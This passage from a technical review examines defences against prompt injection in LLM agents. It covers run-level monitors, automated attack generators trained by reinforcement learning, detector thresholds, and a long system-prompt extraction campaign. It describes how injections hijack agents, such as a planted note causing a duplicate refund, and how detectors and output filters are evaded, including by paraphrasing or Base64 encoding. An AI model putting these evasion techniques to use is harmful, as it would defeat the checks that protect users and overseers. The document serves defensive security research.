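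Because the reviewing model reads the requests together, it may recognise a common purpose that the sum does not reveal. In simulated traffic, this monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than one that examined each session separately, although its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The test covered users who misuse an agent, not injected text. The first-stage scores remain a weak point, since requests that all look harmless may never trigger the review.

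### Monitors trained on whole runs

Other monitors are trained to recognize hijacked runs instead of adding up scores. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small neural network to detect from a run's record whether an injection had taken control, and to mark the steps it affected. The training data came from *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 artificial runs with a label on every step.

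Two patterns in these data are relevant to spread-out attacks. In a partial hijack, the agent serves the attacker for one or two steps and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed execution, it continues normally after reading the injection and obeys it later. A simple classifier based on surface features found 11.1% of the partial hijacks and 17.1% of the delayed executions, while DriftNet found 98.6% and 93.2%. DriftNet flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection, and 2.9% of the harmless runs designed to look suspicious.

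However, one language model generated all the runs and left regularities that a detector can exploit. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that looking up the invented people and companies in a run predicts its label with 86% accuracy. They gave DriftNet features that avoid this shortcut, but the network also reads the text, which contains the names.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested whether detectors trained on AgentDrift also work on AgentDojo. None did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within AgentDojo, so it could learn either benchmark, but training on one did not transfer to the other. DriftNet's code was not public, and they tested their own version of its design.

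Meta's AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, did much better. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The model isn't given the tool results, so an attacker can influence it only through the agent's actions. With an openly available model, AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. Even so, if 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct.

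Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven evaluations of monitors that examine an agent's run, and only one included attackers who adapt to the monitor. Test samples can also be less varied than they look. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tested its monitor on 10,439 attacked runs and 97 harmless ones from AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks, so each task accounts for more than a hundred attacked runs on average. The paper reports that information about the agent's setup raised AUROC by 5.4 points, and organising this information into a profile of the agent's intended purpose added another 5.2. These gains are plausible because the profile gives the monitor evidence that the run alone does not contain, but the test measured them less precisely than the number of runs suggests.

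### Judging an action by what led to it

A monitor that checks a run only after it ends can't prevent the damage. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead judges each consequential action just before it happens, using everything the agent has read and done so far. The paper's attacks work in several steps on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In one example, an agent that issues refunds reads a planted note about an earlier refund that supposedly never reached the customer. The agent checks the order, the amount and the recipient against genuine records, finds that they match, and pays the customer $3,612.59 a second time.

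The planted note makes a false claim and doesn't have to give an order, so adding up scores from a detector that looks for instructions might reveal nothing. PAA, the auditor that Liu and colleagues propose, breaks the action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each value came from and what led the agent to choose it. It blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written changed it in an important way that the user's request doesn't justify, and if that text either steers the agent without the authority to do so or conflicts with other evidence in the run.

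These conditions are necessary because agents constantly depend on outside text. Blocking every action influenced by text within an attacker's reach would have stopped 84% to 100% of the actions that should have gone ahead. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its language model, PAA blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and 6% to 8% of the others. ARGUS, the best of the rival auditors with the same model, blocked 44% to 47% of the actions that advanced an attack and 16% to 33% of the others. But PAA also withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of harmless runs, which would be a serious nuisance in daily use.

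The test covered 3,112 actions from 479 pairs of attacked and harmless runs. Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the connection between actions in the same pair, but they may still be somewhat too narrow because the pairs come from 32 combinations of scenario and agent skill.

The attackers could learn from failed attempts on the agents, but they never optimised against PAA. PAA's language model reads text written by the attacker, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge might mislead it. They also expect PAA to miss a false claim disguised as ordinary data if nothing else in the run contradicts it. In the refund case, an attacker who could both plant the note and alter the payment records might remove the conflict that PAA relies on.

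## Automated attack generators and the defences trained on their output

Few of the agent monitors described above have faced an attacker who optimised against them. Writing such attacks by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use programs that generate, test and improve injections. Developers also collect the injections that work and train models to resist them. A generator that succeeds often can still produce poor training data if its successes are all alike.

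### What the generators search and what they keep

Zhan and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences against indirect injection in an early study of this kind, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used gradient methods such as GCG, whereas most later generators rewrite the whole injection and need only the target's responses. These later generators follow the propose, test and revise loop described earlier, but differ in what they search, what feedback they get, and what they keep between attempts.

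*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-stage cascade that moves on to a stronger attack only if the weaker one fails. The first stage is a standard attack from AgentDojo. The second uses templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy. In the third, a language model that knows how the defence works rewrites the injection over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

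On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the cascade got 75.5% of attacks past PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model finds and removes suspected injections: 8% at the first stage, another 64% at the second and 3.5% at the third. The paper's own defence, the Sanitizer, has a language model rewrite each tool result without the injection. It had stopped every attack in the paper's ordinary AgentDojo test, but the cascade succeeded against it 30% of the time, and more than half of those successes came from the defence-aware rewriting. Defence-aware rewriting seems to have added little against PromptArmor, but only 28% of the cases were left to break by then.

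*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseSafe-Adapt, a system for testing browser agents. It starts with a real injection, usually one found on a live website. If the injection fails, a program reports which parts of the attacker's goal are still unmet. A language model then reads the record of the run to work out why the attack failed, and a generator revises the injection. Repeatedly revising the latest version tends to produce similar attacks, so BrowseSafe-Adapt keeps an archive of attempts, grouped by technique and by which parts of the goal were unmet. It is more likely to pick from groups that have made progress or that it has rarely tried, and it sometimes goes back to the original injection.

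The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. Within 64 attempts per task, BrowseSafe-Adapt raised the success rate to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five agents. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 40.57% of attacks that aimed only to change the answer succeeded, compared with 7.90% of those that had to change something in the application.

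Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, developed AdvJudge-Zero, a fuzzer that targets language models used as judges. A fuzzer is a program that tries many inputs to find ones that make software fail. AdvJudge-Zero looks for short strings that change the judge's verdict from "block" to "allow".

RL-Hammer and PISmith train a language model to write injections, so that it can attack a new task without another long search.

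| Generator | What it searches | Feedback | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A standard attack, then templates, then free rewrites | Success or failure, and the defence's response | Examples of earlier attempts |
| BrowseSafe-Adapt | Wording, formatting and position of an injection | Unmet parts of the goal and a critic's explanation | An archive grouped by technique |
| AdvJudge-Zero | Short strings added to a judge's input | The judge's token probabilities | Strings that change the verdict |
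| RL-Hammer | The parameters of an attacker model | Success or failure on an easy and a hard target | The trained attacker |
| PISmith | The parameters of an attacker model | Success or failure on one target | The trained attacker |

### Training an attacker

RL-Hammer and PISmith both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker model writes a group of injections for the same goal, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each injection more or less likely according to its advantage,

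Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. If one injection in a group of 16 works, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. Early attempts against a strong defence nearly always fail, so plain GRPO makes little progress.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attack generator trained on an easy target and a hard one at once. An injection that works only on the easy target still earns part of the reward, and some of the techniques RL-Hammer learns there also work on the hard one. It reached a 98% attack success rate against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Its injections also evaded three of the four detectors in the study without being trained to, and all four once evasion was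 rewarded. Because the attacker started as an ordinary language model, its injections read as fluent English and don't trigger perplexity filters.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker against a single target. When successes are rare, it rewards the attacker for varying its word choices and gives the few successes extra weight. Both adjustments fade as the success rate rises. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, a single PISmith injection succeeded 87% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. RL-Hammer succeeded 48% of the time and plain GRPO 5%. The PISmith attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of those benchmarks.

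### The larger collection produced the weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the more successful attacker supplies better training data. It ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. PISmith found at least one working injection for 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. PISmith also collected more working injections, 7,132 against 4,282, with half as many attempts.

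They then retrained copies of Qwen3-4B on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to repeat what the original model did when the same task contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They did the same for Llama 3.1 8B, with collections made by attacking that model.

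The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that were not part of the training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers between chat messages. TAP is a search that branches into several rewrites and drops the weakest. The third attack is the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues developed in response to these results.

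| Retrained model | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two tasks. If the two results in the first row came from independent samples, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose tasks where fixed attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results therefore don't estimate how often an attack would succeed in general.

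Differences in competence may also explain part of the gap. The version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.64% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while the version trained on PISmith's completed 60.82%. An agent that gives up more often will also finish fewer of the attacker's tasks. The effect is clearest in Llama, where supervised fine-tuning on either set of attacks cut completion of ordinary tasks from 40.21% to about 16%. Some of that model's resistance probably comes from completing fewer tasks of any kind.

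Even so, the results are good evidence that neither the size of PISmith's collection, which was two-thirds larger, nor its coverage of twice as many tasks made Qwen3-4B clearly harder to hijack.

### Many injections, few techniques

He and colleagues blame the way the attackers learn. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by applying that technique to other tasks. The defended model then trains on thousands of versions of a few techniques and remains vulnerable to other techniques.

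PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety in their attacks, but they measure it by wording. PISmith relaxes this pressure once attacks start to succeed. Wen and colleagues tried four diversity rewards for RL-Hammer and found that the attacker earned them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start. The attacker often settled on a fixed opening and closing around its goal, which anyone could reuse without the attacker model.

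*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a similar problem with jailbreaks. An attacker trained alongside the defending model settled on a narrow set of framings, and the defender then struggled with jailbreaks of a different style. PISmith's method of keeping the wording varied improved diversity only slightly. The paper suggests rewarding new strategies instead, which is roughly what PIPETTE does.

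To do this, He and colleagues needed a measure of technique that ignores wording. They have a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers. If X holds these lists, the next step is to find a small dictionary of techniques, D, and a set of weights, Γ, that minimise

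½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term is small if combinations of dictionary entries reproduce the descriptions well. The second term, weighted by α, favours combinations of few entries. One injection can therefore count as a mixture of two techniques, for example claiming that the task is finished and presenting the attacker's goal as a to-do item.

The explainability score is a language model's grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, of how fully the most relevant dictionary entries explain a new injection. He et al. built dictionaries from the attacks that RL-Hammer and PISmith had each collected at successive stages, then tested how well they explained ChatInject, which neither attacker had seen. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising, or drifted down, after the first two stages.

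The downward drift shows a weakness in the measure, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove the techniques already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated techniques may crowd out rare ones when the dictionary is fitted. The score therefore seems to reflect how prominent a technique is as well as whether it appears. He and colleagues also haven't compared the grader's judgments with human ones. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists measurement among the possible causes of an apparent loss of diversity, since the figures might only reflect the length of the attacks or the number of labels.

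Both collections were narrow by this measure, so narrowness helps more to explain why neither gave good protection than why PISmith's gave less. He and colleagues don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the gap.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE-Red adds a reward for techniques that the dictionary doesn't yet explain:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score).

Success is either 1 or 0. A working injection that the dictionary explains completely earns nothing extra, while one with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker isn't rewarded for novel nonsense. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals, adding unfamiliar attacks so that the attacker can't keep earning extra reward by repeating one new technique. It keeps the old entries so that returning to an earlier technique earns nothing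 extra either.

PIPETTE-Red found working injections for 70.54% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith, and its dictionary's score on ChatInject reached about 0.60. Training on its attacks resulted in the fewest hijacked tasks in all four rows of the table, so an attack generator can have a high success rate and also produce good training data.

The coverage reward may not be the only reason PIPETTE-Red's collection of injections was more varied. At each training step, PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 tasks and wrote 6 injections for each, whereas the other two attackers worked on 4 tasks and wrote 16 or 32 for each. It therefore sampled tasks three times as often over the same number of steps, which could make its collection more varied even without the reward. He and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but their component tests cover the defender's training, so they don't show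 how PIPETTE-Red would have done without the coverage reward.

### Training the agent to carry on

A hardened agent still has to finish the user's task, so it is of little use if it quits whenever a document looks suspicious. The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves a goal the user set.

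A single reward at the end of a run can't tell the agent which step went wrong. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token of an attacked run by comparing two probabilities from the same model:

score = log(p₁ / p₂).

Here p₁ is the token's probability when the model has been told to ignore the injection, and p₂ is its probability when the model has been told to obey it. If p₁ is 30% and p₂ is 10%, the score is about 1.1 and training makes the token more likely. Swapping the values makes the score about −1.1, and training then makes the token less likely. This works only in training, where the developer knows which text is the injection.

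In a test on Qwen3-4B with ChatInject, training with the end-of-run reward alone reduced attack success from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the checks and token scores reduced it further, to 1.43%, and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.48% to 58.10%.

Fixed attacks almost never worked on the hardened agents. Averaged over five attacks on AgentDojo, the success rate was 0.48% for Qwen3-4B and 0.43% for Llama 3.1 8B. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening.

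A detector with a low attack success rate can still make an agent much less useful. Against ChatInject on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard let through 1 attack in 420, while PIPETTE let through 6. But the agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, about half as many as the agent with no defence. When PromptGuard finds an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the part that the agent needs. It did little harm when there was no attack, and the agent completed 63.92% of ordinary tasks, so a test on harmless traffic alone would have missed the problem. PromptGuard's protection also varied by attack. Two of the other four fixed attacks never succeeded against it, but the remaining two succeeded 20.00% and 31.19% of the time.

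Searches that kept rewriting the injection did better than fixed attacks. He et al. gave TAP and the evolutionary search about 250 attempts on each of the 40 difficult tasks. The table shows how many tasks each search hijacked.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
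| | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 20 | 37 |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

PIPETTE did better than Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, two rival defences that also train the model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the reduction from 37 hijacked tasks to 4 is too large to attribute to chance. The result for Llama is weaker evidence, since the searches hijacked only 7 of its 40 tasks even without a defence. The table also omits Qwen3-4B, where the study found its largest gap between the two collections.

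These searches were fairly weak attacks. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and its instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE, although He and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker knows the defence. BrowseSafe-Adapt, by comparison, used large commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7 to write and criticise its attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might break more tasks.

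### What a test report needs to state

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. BrowseSafe-Adapt's original injections succeeded about 2% of the time on average, and its revised ones succeeded on 79% of tasks. But 64 independent attacks with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once on 73% of tasks (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) without any feedback. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so repetition alone would probably succeed on fewer. A control group with the same number of attempts and no feedback would show how much the revisions added.

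The budget also includes training. RL-Hammer's attacker wrote about 99,000 injections (310 goals, 8 versions of each, 40 passes) before its test, so its "single attempt" took far more work than a single attempt with a fixed template. Reports should also state whether they count single attempts or the best of several. Yin and colleagues give both for PISmith, which succeeded against GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo in 62% of single attempts and at least once in ten attempts on 78% of tasks. If each attempt had an independent 62% chance of success, ten would almost never all fail, so either some tasks were much harder than others or the ten injections were too similar.

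The feedback an attack generator receives determines which real attacker the test represents. *Learning to Inject* (2026) separates two signals that its attacker receives: whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, and whether it also completed the user's task. Someone who plants an injection can often observe the first. The second is realistic mainly for a developer testing its own system, or for an attacker practising on a copy. The searches against PIPETTE had access to every tool call and result, which is more than most outsiders would have.

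An attack generator can also game the score that guides its search. Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacker for making a target string more probable in the output of StruQ, a model trained to separate instructions from data. The attacker learned to repeat the string many times, which raised the score without showing a weakness in the defence. Success should therefore be measured separately from the score, for example by checking whether the agent sent the money.

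Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* remarks that a count of successful attacks "measures how busy the red team was". It suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered. That is a better question, but the answer depends on how the vendor sorted the attacks, and one who sorts by wording can report a large number. Vendors should describe their sorting method and ideally have people check a sample.

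Finally, a report needs to state whether anyone retrained the attacker after the defence changed. Unit 42, a vendor describing its own method, claims that retraining judges on AdvJudge-Zero's output cut the attack's success rate from 99% to near zero. The value of that result depends on what Unit 42 ran against the retrained judges. If it replayed the old strings, the result shows only that the judges learned to recognise them. Running the fuzzer from scratch on the retrained judges would test whether they had become harder to fool.

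RL-Hammer's results show how much an attacker's success can depend on the models it trained on. An attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B always succeeded against that model but never against GPT-4o. Testing GPT-4o with those injections would have made it look secure, but after training on both models, the attacker succeeded against GPT-4o 98% of the time. Similarly, an agent trained to resist an earlier attacker may still be vulnerable to a new one trained against the updated agent. *Heads of Security* (2026), a study of another defence, names the model each RL-Hammer attacker trained on, so readers can take this into account.

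In PIPETTE's only round of attack and training so far, He and colleagues attacked the original model, trained the agent on the results, and then tested it with searches that start afresh on each task. They did not train a new attacker against the hardened agent, and they suggest that such an attacker might find too few successes to learn from. But PISmith is designed to learn from rare successes, and it succeeded 87% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 11% for TAP. Training PISmith against a PIPETTE agent would therefore be a much harder test than the searches the agent has passed so far.

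## Thresholds, false alarms and checks that do not read the text

A detector can fail even when no attacker adapts to it. Its operator has to choose a threshold before deployment using the available sample texts, but later attacks and documents may score quite differently. In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas measured this by setting each detector's threshold once and then changing the attacks.

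### One threshold for every attack

Biswas tested three downloadable detectors: the second version of Protect AI's classifier and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a collection of direct injections. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, far below the usual default of 0.5, because the detectors gave nearly all of these prompts scores close to zero.

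Biswas then kept the thresholds fixed and ran the detectors on jailbreaks, on emails and tables with an instruction added at the end, and on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Some of the added instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others changed the form of the model's answer, for example to emoji or another language. Each cell below gives the detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate on harmless texts of the same kind.

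| Texts | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 45% / 1% | 47% / 1% | 16% / 1% |
| Jailbreaks | 86% / 1% | 99% / 17% | 92% / 20% |
| Documents, scams and misinformation | 35% / 40% | 78% / 14.5% | 10% / 3% |
| Documents, changed form of answer | 31% / 40% | 31% / 14.5% | 3% / 3% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% |

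The detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, even though Biswas had set the thresholds on harmless prompts from the same collection. They did much better on jailbreaks, which are close to what their developers built them to catch. When the injected instructions changed the form of the answer, Protect AI's classifier was more likely to flag a clean document than an injected one.

Many of the missed attacks would have worked. Biswas ran the document injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and about four in ten succeeded. The two larger detectors missed 53% to 68% of the successful injections, about the same as their miss rate for all the document injections.

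The surrounding document seems to hide the injection from Protect AI's classifier. A set of harmlessly worded instructions averaged 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, since an instruction scored 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around it but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding. An attacker who plants an instruction in an ordinary email may therefore get some of the benefit of entropy mimicry without trying. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero with or without a document, because it responds mainly to harmful content.

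Biswas also tried a simple adaptive attack. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, and the attack kept the one with the lowest detector score. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 65% to 87% for Protect AI's classifier. But the paraphrases were less effective on the target model. Only 15% of them evaded Prompt Guard 2 and still worked, compared with 16.5% for Protect AI's classifier.

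Unaltered injections had succeeded more often in the earlier test on the same target model, where 23% got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 29% did so with Protect AI's classifier. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different numbers of injections, but paraphrasing apparently improved evasion and lowered attack success. An attacker who also checked whether each paraphrase still worked could avoid much of this loss.

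### Confident mistakes

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about one in five texts scoring 0.2 is an attack. Biswas found that missed attacks scored 0.01 or lower on average in every test with enough misses to measure. Those averages had to be low, because an attack counted as missed only if it scored below a threshold that was never higher than 0.028.

The scores of all attacks, caught and missed, are better evidence of poor calibration. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the scams and misinformation because any score of 0.004 or more raised an alarm. The average score of all these attacks, caught or missed, was 0.09, so at most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or above. An operator using the default threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 81%.

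A standard calibration check would not have revealed the problem. It groups texts by score, compares each group's average score with its share of attacks, and averages the differences over all texts. For the same detector and texts, this gave an error of only 0.06. But just 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that scored every text at zero would have had an error of about 0.07, and its error would be lower still if attacks were rarer.

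An operator can plan for uncertain scores more easily than for confident mistakes. Suppose an application blocks texts that score above 0.8, accepts those below 0.2, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer would see an attack that scores 0.4, but the application would accept one that scores 0.001. Lowering the review threshold to 0.001 would also send the reviewer many harmless texts. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because the attack would still rank among the harmless texts.

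### Tuning on the test set

Researchers can make a detector look better by choosing a new threshold for each test set. Suppose harmless support tickets score up to 0.2 and attacks in tickets score 0.3 to 0.6. Harmless contracts score up to 0.6, and attacks in contracts score 0.7 to 0.9. With thresholds of 0.25 for tickets and 0.65 for contracts, the detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms.

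A deployed detector with one threshold could not match this result. At 0.25 it would flag many harmless contracts, and at 0.65 it would miss every attack in a ticket. Tuning the threshold separately on each test set hides this conflict. It also lets the researcher use harmless examples from the same kind of traffic as the test, which an operator may not have before deployment.

When Biswas tuned the thresholds separately as a check, however, the detection rates got worse. Protect AI's classifier went from missing 69% of the instructions that changed the form of the answer to missing 99%. At the fixed threshold, it had flagged 40% of harmless documents, and cutting that to 1% required raising the threshold to its maximum. Its earlier detection rate had depended on an unacceptable number of false alarms, and no threshold would have made it useful.

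A language model used as a judge caught only 20% of the same attacks, but its AUROC was 0.91 and it flagged just 0.1% of harmless documents. Biswas concludes that its scores separate attacks from harmless documents and that only the threshold was wrong. Lowering the threshold would probably help, but the re-tuning experiment covers only the three classifiers, so it doesn't show by how much.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows that a detector can generally rank injections above harmless prompts and still miss most of them at a low false-positive rate. The researchers trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on other collections. On a collection of 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.84 but detected only 10% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

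A detector with a higher AUROC can even detect fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate. On a collection whose harmless prompts contain suspicious words, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.88 for one based on DeBERTa. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the simple classifier detected 23% of attacks and the DeBERTa classifier 35%. The DeBERTa result varied widely with the choice of training examples, so its lead is uncertain. Protect AI's classifier, used without retraining, detected no attacks on this collection at the same false-positive rate.

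The researchers read these detection rates off each test set's own results, so each set seems to have had its own threshold. A single threshold chosen in advance could miss more attacks or exceed the 1% limit. The rates are therefore low even under favourable conditions.

### False alarms that a higher threshold does not remove

Harmless texts can also get confident but wrong scores. Shire and Kim examined the scores their best detector gave to difficult harmless prompts, most of which discuss security or AI. In one training run, 63% scored 0.1 or lower and 32% scored 0.9 or higher, with few in between. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore remove few of the false alarms.

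They tried thresholds across the whole range for three detectors, each trained five times. No detector reached an F1 of at least 0.95 at any threshold while flagging at most 10% of the difficult harmless prompts from public collections. That limit was already generous for software that blocks prompts automatically. The lowest false-positive rates that met the F1 target averaged 23% to 28%, depending on the detector.

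The error rates also varied by subject. At the same threshold, a detector based on the small language model DistilBERT flagged 0.2% of harmless medical texts but 25% of harmless legal ones. It caught over 99% of the attacks written for medical settings but only 44% of those written for programming.

Training on more harmless prompts that resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but many remained on prompts from public collections. A developer who writes both the additional training examples and the test examples could easily miss this difference.

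Shire and Kim also tested 405 attacks disguised with lookalike characters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. Their own detectors caught 97% to 99%, but they had trained those detectors on the same kinds of disguise. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32%, though the disguises explain little of that low rate, since it caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Another public detector, DeBERTa-PI, caught 97%, which is not very impressive because it also flagged 80% of the difficult harmless prompts.

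### A campaign of 500 rounds

A test can also be too short to find a defence's weaknesses. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran an automated attacker for up to 500 rounds of 10 attacks each. The attacker used direct injection to try to extract three secrets from the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had its safety filters turned off. After each round it rewrote the best attempts, adapted to the refusals and tried strategies it had seldom used.

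Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.3 to the attack's score, and the bot's name and phrases copied from the system prompt added smaller amounts. A defence counted as broken when an attack scored at least 0.9, so three secrets in one reply were enough to break it. With no defence in place, reaching that score took nine rounds.

| Defence | How it works | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|---|
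| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a language model check the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules | The system prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The system prompt claims priority over the user | 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules appear at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Separate code blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt | Not in 500 |
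| All of these combined | | Not in 500 |
| All except the output filter | | Not in 500 |

Input screening, the only detector of injected text in this group, was the first defence to fail. The next four to fail depended on the model obeying its security instructions. Each of the five seems to have been tested in only one long campaign, so small differences, such as 39 rounds versus 49, may be due to chance.

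None of these five defences had broken after 25 rounds, although all had leaked something. The sandwich defence had leaked text in one of 250 attacks, and its score of 0.05 corresponds to a single copied phrase. All five would have passed a short test that checked only for complete disclosure, and the sandwich defence might have passed a much stricter one.

A small test can easily miss a successful attack. The sandwich defence broke after at most 2,770 attacks. If every attack had the same 1 in 2,770 chance of success, a rough calculation gives a test of 250 attacks only about a 9% chance of finding one that worked. The attacker also learned as it went, so its early attempts were probably weaker than average.

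The defences failed abruptly, with scores jumping from near zero to 0.9 or more in a single round. It is more likely that the attacker eventually found a pretext the model accepted than that repeated attacks wore the defences down. The defences stayed the same, and Deep and colleagues did not test attacks that build up over several messages. Once the model accepted a pretext, it probably revealed the secrets together. In one example, the attacker got a fragment of the instructions by disguising its request as a programming task. When it added a reason why the program needed the real secrets, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.95.

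Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed against models trained to resist injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced. The tests used Shade, an adaptive attack system from the security company Gray Swan, to plant injections in programming tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

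Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure rate as climbing towards certainty, but the increase slows down. If the attempts were independent, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so the much lower 63% suggests that some tasks were far harder to attack than others. These figures don't compare the model with and without a separate detector, so we can't tell from them how much a detector would add.

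### What an output filter can catch

The output filter in the long campaign ignores the attacker's message and checks the model's reply. It only has to recognise a short list of known text, not an unlimited variety of attacks, and the attacker can't persuade ordinary code to make an exception. Deep and colleagues ran three campaigns of 5,000 attacks against the filter alone and three against all the defences combined. They report no leaks in any campaign, though they give the total as 15,000 attacks, which would fit three campaigns instead of six.

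The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text from the system prompt. If a reply contained a secret in Base64 or spelled out letter by letter, the filter would let it through and the scoring program would give it zero, so the attacker would get no sign that it had succeeded. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded secrets. The test therefore shows that the filter blocked exact copies, but not whether the attacker obtained the secrets in another form.

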